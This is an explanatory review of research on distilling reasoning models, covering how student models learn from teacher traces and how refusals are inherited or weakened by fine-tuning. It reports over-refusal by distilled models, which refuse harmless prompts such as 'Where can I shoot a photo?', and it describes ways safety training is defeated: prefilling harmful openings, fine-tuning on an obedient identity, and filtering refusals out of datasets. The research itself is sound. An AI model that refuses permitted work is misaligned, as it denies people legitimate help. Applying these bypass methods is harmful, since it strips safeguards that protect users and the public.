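Budget forcing controls how long the student works on a problem. When the student is about to end its trace, the software can block the end marker and add "Wait", so the student continues. In one example, the student first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. The technique doesn't change the weights, so the extra points come from ability the student already had after SFT.

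Producing the 1,000 examples took more work than their number suggests, because the teacher had to answer all 59,029 questions before the team could select from them. The selection also mattered. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen traces scored 36.7% on AIME, and one trained on 1,000 chosen only for variety scored 26.7%, no better than the starting model. A student trained on all the traces scored 53.3%, but with 30 problems that is only one more correct answer than the student trained on the selected 1,000 got. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the other 58,000 traces helped.

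DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than Gemini for this student. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later s1.1 models used traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe s1.1 as the better model.

### What the student learns from a trace

The automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the traces in the s1 dataset as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much such errors matter. Their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and their student was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained copies of the student on altered versions of 4,618 correct maths examples, each with a trace and a written solution. For the wrong-answer test, they instead used an equal number of other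 examples.

| Training data | Average of four maths tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
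| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% | 26.7% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% | 13.3% |

(The paper prints 56.7% as the starting model's average, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The last row gives the most direct comparison of traces with answers. Training on the written solutions alone, which included step-by-step explanations, made the student slightly worse. Training on the same problems with their traces improved it by 12 points. The student had already been trained as an assistant and could presumably write neat solutions, so it may have had little to learn from more of them. Training without the traces may also have taught it to skip working it would otherwise have done.

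Length alone doesn't account for the benefit. After training on traces with 67% of their steps deleted, the student wrote nine times as much as the starting model and used reflective words 45 times as often, yet its average score did not improve. Shuffling the steps removed nearly all of the benefit, even though none were deleted. The order of the steps evidently matters a great deal, as one would expect if the student is learning when to check a result or try another method.

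Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because a trace with a wrong final answer may contain one mistake among hundreds of sound steps and so still provide many good examples. Even so, the student trained on these traces solved three fewer AIME problems, which account for most of the drop in its average.

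The results for random digits have a simple statistical explanation. If the software replaces 70% of the digits with random ones, the correct digit still appears in a given position with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

Each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. A student that learns these frequencies perfectly will still give the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't learn from the data which one is right. This would explain why the score barely changes at 70% and collapses at 100%. The student can apparently tolerate a lot of noise in the content, as long as some of it is correct.

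### The teacher's way of thinking aloud

Students also copy the style of the traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted types of words in responses to AIME problems and found that a distilled student used human-sounding expressions and logical connectors much like its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The paper suggests that R1's style of reasoning may itself be more effective.

Some of that style came from DeepSeek's annotators, who rewrote early traces in a conversational first person because users found this more engaging. As a result, R1 says "I" more often than its precursor. DeepSeek warns that such wording may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A student model that copies the wording could seem just as trustworthy while being less accurate.

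Li and colleagues' results suggest that words such as "wait" contribute little, because the student kept most of its gain when the team removed every sentence containing them. A trace can still switch methods without using such a word. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that students learned more efficiently from R1's traces than from QwQ's, and identified the variety of approaches within a trace as the key to successful distillation. It also found that Qwen students gained more from QwQ's traces than Llama students did. QwQ is a Qwen model, so similarity between teacher and student may have helped.

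### Where small students fail

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which small students got much worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data.

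A small student model may not be reliable enough to complete a long trace correctly. As a rough illustration, suppose a student gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete a 20-step solution without error about 54% of the time, but a 200-step solution only about 0.2% of the time. Checking its work can help if the student is good enough to recognise its errors. Otherwise, the rechecking it copies from the teacher only adds steps where it can make mistakes.

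DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student shows that small models can sometimes learn from a very strong teacher. Even with a base model specialised in mathematics and about 800,000 training examples, it solved fewer than half as many AIME problems as the 32-billion-parameter student.

### Does training draw out ability or add it?

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their student could already reason, because pretraining had exposed it to large amounts of reasoning text, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 traces only activated this ability. They compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, also concludes that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights.

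Li and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained a student with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The student did about as well as one trained with full fine-tuning, although earlier research had found LoRA much weaker on tasks that require new knowledge. They infer that the student mostly learned patterns of reasoning.

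A single attempt per problem can't settle the matter, because a higher score may mean that the student now solves reliably what its base model solved occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the student should do much better than its base when given one attempt and no better when given 256.

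*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning and with DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning was limited by what the base model could already do. The distilled student clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts, which the paper attributes to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

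Lucky guesses probably don't explain the student's lead. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses help a weak model more than a strong one, so they should narrow the gap. However, the base model may have an ability that is too rare to show up in 256 attempts. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will probably fail all 256, and a student that solves the problem regularly will seem to have learned something entirely new.

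Researchers also disagree about what the teacher adds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the wider range of problems the student can solve to new knowledge in the teacher's text rather than to its reasoning patterns. A trace may introduce a theorem or trick that is new to the student, as well as show how to check a result.

The supposed limit on reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can take a model beyond what its base model could do. It accepts that a teacher can introduce patterns that rewards for correct answers might never reveal, but notes that the result then depends on the teacher's quality, the number of traces and the data mixture.

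The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. A thousand examples can't teach much new mathematics, so the s1 student probably improved mostly by using what its base model had already learned. DeepSeek trained its students on about 800 times as many examples, which leaves far more room for them to learn new methods and facts. Giving the s1 student and its base model hundreds of attempts per problem would test this explanation. If it is right, the student should do little better than the base model.

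Some of the base model's latent ability may also come from other models. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces, it ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2-Math-7B. So a model can develop some reasoning skill without seeing such traces.

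### How far this revises the 2023 verdict

The 2025 results show that the failure of broad imitation in 2023 did not reflect a general limit on learning from a stronger model's text. The newer students started from far better base models, practised on problems with checkable answers, and learned from text that included reasoning traces. Because all three changed at once, comparing 2023 with 2025 can't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues' deletion test does isolate the effect of the traces, and it suggests that they were essential for that student.

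The new results also resemble the local imitation of 2023, which closed about 64% of LLaMA 13B's gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions. On AIME, the s1 student without budget forcing closed about 70% of its gap to Gemini:

$$\frac{50.0 - 26.7}{60.0 - 26.7} \approx 0.70$$

The tests are too different, and AIME too small, for the similarity to mean much, but both students had concentrated practice on the kind of task they were tested on. DeepSeek could discard wrong answers because its maths and coding problems had known solutions or automatic tests. A developer who wants to copy a chatbot's advice on history or law has no comparable filter.

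Gudibande and colleagues' advice to start with a better base model still holds, since DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored higher on every test as their size increased. But many American developers now hide their models' reasoning traces, so outsiders may get only the finished solutions, and training on those alone did not help the student model in Li and colleagues' experiment.

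## Does a base model learn to refuse from its teacher's answers?

A base model readily learns to refuse from its teacher's answers if enough of those answers are refusals. Gudibande and colleagues saw signs of this in models they trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language, and scored the responses automatically for toxicity. The more ChatGPT text a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was. They say this happened because the model learned to abstain as ChatGPT does, and they count it as a real benefit of imitation. A developer with a strong base model could copy some of the harmlessness that OpenAI trained into ChatGPT without paying people to write examples.

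The test measures only offensive language, which is just part of what people usually mean by safety, so a polite guide to poisoning someone could score very well. It also doesn't count refusals, and some of the improvement may come from ChatGPT's formal tone, which the students copied very early in training. A student that declined every request would also do well, because the score doesn't penalise over-refusal.

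### Refusals that come from pretraining

A base model may refuse before it is trained on any teacher's answers. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the time on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, were pretrained after ChatGPT's release, so they may have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. The third, LLaMA 7B, was pretrained earlier and still refused about half of the instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, often a claim that it didn't know how to help. Vicuna, which LMSYS made by training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations, refused with long moral explanations. A base model predicts likely text, and an assistant that receives a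 criminal request is fairly likely to refuse. Training on ChatGPT's answers seems to have made Vicuna refuse more often and in ChatGPT's wording.

The 48% figure depends heavily on how the testers phrased the prompt. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, although in many of these refusals the model again said it did not know the answer.

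### Adding a few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of including refusals in the training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of the Alpaca data, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated. They checked the model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions and found that 44 were unsafe.

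Bianchi and colleagues then made safety examples from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, also a proprietary model, turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the 20,000 ordinary ones and trained a new student on each mixture.

Only 100 safety examples made the students' answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Ordinary ability hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the student scored 79.7% without safety examples and 79.3% with 2,000. Results were much the same for LLaMA 13B and for Falcon 7B, an unrelated base model.

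How well the refusals generalised depended on the form of the requests in the training data. Some students trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". The students trained only on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Even the student trained without safety examples tended to reject a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it would write an argument for one when instructed to.

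With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the student refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The prompts came from XSTest, a test made to measure over-refusal.

### Why refusals are easy to copy but hard to place

A chatbot's refusals resemble one another far more than its other answers do. Many GPT-3.5 Turbo refusals open with an apology or with "As an AI language model", whatever the request was. Training on a few hundred refusals therefore raises the probability of the same few opening tokens, and once the student has written those, the rest of the refusal follows easily. Learning when to refuse is harder, because training rewards the student for using any feature of the prompt that predicts a refusal, and a single alarming word is often a good predictor.

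A toy calculation shows why more refusals can lead to more over-refusal. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 5% of the safety prompts, all of which the teacher refuses, and in 10 of the 20,000 ordinary prompts, all of which it answers. With $S$ safety examples, a student that went by this word alone would refuse a prompt containing it with probability

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{kill}) = \frac{0.05\,S}{0.05\,S + 10}$$

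This is 33% for 100 safety examples, 71% for 500 and 91% for 2,000. Real students also use the rest of the prompt, so they would probably do better on a question about killing weeds. But the calculation suggests that a developer should add harmless requests that use the same words. If 100 of the ordinary prompts contained "kill" instead of 10, the 91% would fall to 50%.

### When dataset makers filter refusals out

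People who publish a chatbot's answers as training data can first remove the refusals, for example by deleting every answer that contains a stock phrase like "As an AI language model". They may do this to avoid over-refusal or to get a student model without the provider's restrictions. All the remaining examples show the teacher answering the request. If a base model trained on them still refuses, that tendency comes from its pretraining, and training on thousands of direct answers probably weakens it.

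The closest evidence comes from the student that Bianchi and colleagues trained without safety examples. LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful instructions in the LessWrong test, but after training on the Alpaca data it gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50. The two tests used different instructions and counted responses differently, so the size of the drop in refusals is uncertain. The Alpaca data also wasn't filtered to remove refusals. It probably contained few because few of its prompts asked for anything harmful.

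A careless filter may leave enough refusals to affect the student. If a dataset has 2,000 refusals and the filter catches 95% of them, 100 remain, the number at which Bianchi and colleagues first saw an effect. Searching for phrases can also delete answers such as "I don't know". The student would then have fewer examples of such answers to learn from and might guess more.

### Are political refusals copied too?

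Some teachers also refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. DeepSeek-R1 avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China, even when users run the model themselves. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that two OpenAI models and one Meta model did not flag as unsafe. R1 answered about 97% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the rest outright. In both cases it skipped its usual reasoning.

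The six models distilled from R1 almost never censored their answers. On the same prompts, they did so 0.15% to 0.30% of the time, or in about 15 to 30 answers each, mostly about Tiananmen Square. In one case, a distilled model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its trace and then gave a standard refusal. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have ended up in the 800,000 training examples.

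They also tested whether SFT could transfer the behaviour on purpose. They added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the student censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, the rate was 82%, but replacing those ten answers with one fixed refusal sentence raised it to 98.5%, as would be expected if uniform refusals are the easiest to copy. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics, and the student skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions.

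This student was already a Chinese assistant before this training, so a plain base model might need more examples. Thirty answers were also about 3% of the data in this experiment, but would be less than 0.004% of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The low rates in R1's own students are therefore compatible with a few censored answers in their data, but probably not with a large share.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives another example of refusals that didn't transfer. The teacher was trained to refuse only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Two students that learned from its text refused 3.0% and 1.5% of the prompts with the trigger, about as few as their base models did. Students that learned from its token probabilities refused 69.0% and 85.5%. A proprietary teacher usually returns only text, so a student may well fail to learn a refusal that its teacher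 gives only in rare circumstances.

Perplexity, an AI search company, got a very different result for one of R1's students. Its *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, which introduces a version of that student retrained to remove the censorship, reports a "China Censorship" score of 80.53, presumably a percentage, for the original. Naseh and colleagues found 0.15% for the same model.

Much of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. Perplexity looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers in several languages, while Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock statements in English. *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows Chinese models changing the subject, leaving out facts or repeating official narratives, and warns that searching for refusal phrases misses such answers. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) also reports suppressed reasoning on sensitive prompts in R1's 7-billion-parameter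 Qwen student.

R1's outright refusals evidently did not transfer to most of its students' answers, but its subtler evasions may have. Perplexity's figure is weak evidence that the evasions transferred, because the company was promoting its own alternative and gave no score for the Llama model that the student started from. Applying both scoring methods to the same answers from the student and that Llama model would show how much of the slant came from R1.

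### Where distilled reasoning models decide to refuse

R1 refuses harmful requests partly because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with a safety scorer, which had been trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek documented no safety training for the students. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied two of these students, made from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with two other open models.

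They first tested whether the reasoning trace affects the decision. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they had the model write five traces and then five answers from each trace. Another model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In the Llama student, the scores for one prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.11 among answers that followed the same trace. So the trace accounts for much of the variation, and the prompt alone often doesn't determine whether the student will refuse.

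To find where in the trace the outcome is determined, the researchers picked 32 prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In the Llama student, the first sentence often determined the outcome.

One of the prompts was a request for instructions on identity theft. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". With the same two openings, the Qwen student scored 1.00 and 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the association from R1, but they didn't test R1 itself.

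The student may have learned from R1's examples to continue these two openings differently. "I'm trying to figure out" is a natural way to start on a maths problem, and in R1's maths traces, openings like it lead to a solution. "Someone is asking me" treats the prompt as a request from another person, which the model could decline. The student's choice of opening would then determine, before it has considered the harm, whether it refuses. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a few of the other openings don't fit it neatly.

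OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-OSS-20B, another model in the study, for safety. It taught the model to recall written safety policies and reason about them in its trace, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a safety-aware judge approved. On 32 prompts chosen in the same way, the model's decision formed gradually over the trace. In one example, it named the policy that a request violated before refusing. Its average compliance score was 0.23, compared with 0.62 for the Llama student, but because the prompts were borderline, some of its extra refusals may have been unnecessary.

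Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. Their comparison can't establish this, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and differs in many ways besides its safety training.

### A pattern of declining or the judgment behind it

Student models learn more than the wording of a refusal. The student models in Bianchi et al. declined malicious instructions that weren't in their training data, so they must have learned something general about what to refuse. Part of that probably came from pretraining, since LLaMA refused many harmful requests without training on a teacher's answers.

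Judgment would also require the student to tell apart requests that look alike, and the evidence that students can do this is much weaker. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral prompts, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Yet they refused only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would often have been the better response. Together with the identity-theft traces and the refusals to discuss shooting a photo, these results suggest that students mostly inherit a pattern of declining, triggered by cues that only roughly match the teacher's reasons.

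The teacher's refusals may not contain enough information to teach the student which similar requests it should answer. A refusal to explain how to commit a burglary might mention the law, but it doesn't show whether the teacher would have helped a locksmith or a novelist. To teach these distinctions, a developer also has to send the teacher requests like theirs and train the student on its answers to the harmless ones.

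## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's existing safety training?

Many developers who fine-tune on a teacher's answers start from an assistant model that already refuses harmful requests. Training on harmless data can weaken those refusals. This also happens when people wrote the answers, so a drop in refusals after training on a teacher's text doesn't show that the teacher caused it.

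### Ordinary instruction data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on two safety-trained assistants: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its interface, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained copies of each for one pass through either Alpaca, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, or Dolly, which contains about 15,000 examples written by people. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got the worst score.

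| Starting model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

In both models, Dolly caused an increase nearly three quarters as large as Alpaca's. The difference can't be attributed to text-davinci-003, because the prompts also differed and Alpaca has more than three times as many examples. At 128 examples per update, one pass through Alpaca takes about 400 updates, compared with about 120 for Dolly.

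Larger learning rates and smaller batches also generally led to more harmful answers. More passes through Alpaca didn't consistently make the models more harmful, perhaps because overfitting made them less able to give a useful harmful answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, repeated the Dolly experiment on three open-weight assistants. They used harmful requests from five of the 11 categories in the 2023 test and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that gives 0 for a refusal and 1 for full, specific help. The starting scores below come from a separate experiment with untranslated English requests in the paper.

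| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 |

The grader gives partial credit for vague help, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the model complied with 30% of the requests. The figures also don't establish whether newer models are more fragile than older ones, because the two teams used different graders and training methods. But no teacher model wrote the Dolly answers, so at least part of the safety loss in these experiments came from fine-tuning itself.

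### Reasoning traces

The student models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned from far more text, most of it about maths, code and science. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest of them with Llama 3.3 70B, the assistant it was fine-tuned from. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe.

| Test | Number of prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, safe | R1's Llama student, safe | R1, safe |
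|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Spear phishing (targeted deception by message) | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. The difference on MITRE is about 18 responses and may be chance, and Llama already had almost no safety on phishing before fine-tuning. The AirBench and code interpreter results are much stronger evidence.

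On those two tests, the student was also less safe than R1. If training had only moved it from Llama's behaviour towards R1's, its AirBench score should have fallen by at most 1.3 points, but it fell by 6.9. However, a partly trained version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and that version may have been less safe than the finished model.

The student became more cautious than Llama on some requests and less safe on others. It fully refused 4.4% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It was also 11 points safer than Llama on hateful and toxic requests, but more than 20 points less safe in categories such as security risks.

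A much smaller amount of reasoning data can also weaken safety training considerably. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked several models 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection and had a moderation model judge the answers. Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues trained that model on 1,000 of R1's reasoning traces to make s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to 60.4%. The rate was 50.7% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and 29.5% for LIMO, another student trained on reasoning examples.

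Huang and colleagues treat Qwen-32B-Instruct as the starting model for all three, but DeepSeek's report lists plain Qwen2.5-32B as the starting model for its student. Some of the gap may therefore reflect safety training that this student never had. The result for s1.1 is a cleaner before-and-after comparison. BeaverTails includes some mild requests (the paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word), so 60.4% isn't the share of seriously dangerous requests the model would fulfil.

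The damage extends beyond refusals, though some behaviours improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six kinds of behaviour. On HADES, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, the safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. The table gives averages for four other measures. The paper classes each student's training as either SFT on reasoning traces or distillation.

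| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | "SFT" students | "Distilled" students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on 1,200 provocative text openings | 17.7% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, with neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Correct answers on short moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 52.5% |
| Personal data leaked despite examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 82.7% | 5.1% |

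The personal data came from a collection of Enron emails. The distilled students leaked much less of it than the instruction-tuned models, while the SFT students leaked far more. The SFT students also refused 82.7% of the harmless moral questions, so their low accuracy on those questions reflects over-refusal as well as poor judgement.

The paper's categories overlap, so the differences between these columns can't separate the effects of SFT from those of distillation. Its SFT students include s1.1-1.5B, which was trained on R1's traces, as DeepSeek's students were. The paper also compares DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although DeepSeek built that student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Part of the apparent change may therefore predate the student's training on R1's text.

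### Separating the teacher's text from the rest of training

Measuring the effect of the teacher's text would require training copies of one assistant on the same questions, with the same number of updates and answer format, and changing only who wrote the answers. None of these studies did that. The Dolly experiments, the Llama comparison and the s1.1 result do have the right starting model, so they show that fine-tuning changed the assistant, but not how much of the change depended on who wrote the data.

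Testing the original s1 and s1.1 on the same harmful requests could help isolate the teacher's effect. Both were trained from the same starting model on the same 1,000 questions, but s1 learned from Gemini's answers and s1.1 from R1's. The two teachers' traces may also differ in length, which would complicate the comparison.

Two more controls would help. Training a copy on the starting assistant's own answers to those questions would show the effect of extra training without a new teacher. Training another copy on R1's finished solutions, without the traces, would show how much of the effect depends on the format. Li and colleagues ran a similar deletion test but measured only maths scores.

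### Safety in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 2.1% when they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue.

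The opening words had a similarly strong effect in the other direction. When the team supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to over 50%. The team calls this weakness shallow safety alignment. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as a known property of current models.

A few updates can change those opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. This experiment used harmful data, so it supports the explanation for harmless data only indirectly.

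A toy calculation shows how harmless data might have a similar effect. Suppose an assistant opens with a refusal 99% of the time on a plainly harmful request and 80% of the time on a borderline one. Suppose also that training on thousands of direct answers makes a refusal less likely everywhere, lowering its log-odds by 3. The new probability is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-3)}}$$

where $s$ is the old log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. The first request has $s = 4.6$, so the model still refuses it 83% of the time. The second has $s = 1.4$, and its refusal rate falls to 17%. This might explain why the loss in the 2023 experiments was uneven, with malware and fraud among the categories that consistently deteriorated most. Perhaps the models' refusals were weaker there to begin with.

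Most harmless examples probably do little to weaken refusals directly. SFT pushes down the score of every token other than the teacher's, with a strength equal to that token's current probability. If an assistant gives a refusal's first token a probability of 0.001 when someone asks for a recipe, training on the recipe barely pushes that token's score down. If it gives the token a probability of 0.9 because it mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, training on a direct answer pushes the score down 900 times as hard. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that harmless examples of this second kind can make a model comply more often with harmful requests.

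The choice of teacher could matter, because a teacher that refuses less than the student will answer some harmless questions the student would have declined. Training on each of those answers pushes the student strongly away from refusing, so a dataset with only a few such questions might weaken refusals more than its size suggests.

### Recognising harm but complying anyway

A fine-tuned model might comply because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. They collect the activations from responses in which a model complies and from others in which it refuses, and use the difference between the averages as a "direction" for compliance. The projection

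$$\frac{\langle h, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

then measures how far a new set of activations $h$ points along the direction $v$. They can find a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way.

*DataShield* (2026) applied this approach to Llama3-8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. The compliance score on harmful requests rose considerably, while the score for perceived harmfulness changed only slightly. The activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. The paper concludes that the model could still tell the two apart but had become more inclined to comply.

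Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar shift after training on reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a strongly negative compliance score on harmful requests, while s1.1-7B, the student fine-tuned from it, had a strongly positive one. When asked to classify harmful requests, the reasoning models in the study correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

These projections are correlational, but Orgad and colleagues have some causal evidence that producing harmful answers and refusing depend on largely separate weights. When they set the weights most responsible for harmful answers to zero, the models could still refuse. Disabling refusal also did not remove the ability to produce harmful answers. They describe refusal as a gate in front of an ability that safety training leaves in place.

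If that is right, harmless fine-tuning may only have to weaken the gate. The team tested this by disabling the harmful-answer weights before training on Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B's final harmfulness score was 0.036, compared with 0.300 for the intact model. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is much less convincing. Its final score was 0.153, compared with 0.224 for the intact model, but disabling the weights had also lowered its starting score, to 0.013. Its score therefore rose by about 0.14 during training, slightly more than the intact model's 0.13.

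### A habit of solving the task

Reasoning data might also teach a student to treat every prompt as a problem to solve. Each of DeepSeek's reasoning examples begins with a problem and ends with a solution. A student that learns this pattern too broadly may start working on a harmful request before considering whether it should help.

The behaviour of R1's students partly fits this account. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models refused when their trace included a judgement that the request was unsafe, and answered when it did not. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity-theft traces, a problem-solving opening usually led to compliance, which is also consistent with the account.

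The 2023 paper on fine-tuning also shows that training a model to obey harmless requests can make it obey harmful ones. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which a model adopts an obedient identity and agrees to innocuous requests. Training on them raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 87.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The team designed these conversations to defeat the safety training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary maths data teaches the same obedience.

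The habit can't be the full explanation, because some reasoning students refuse more harmless questions than their baselines do. Training seems to disrupt how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so the same model can answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

### Reasoning towards compliance

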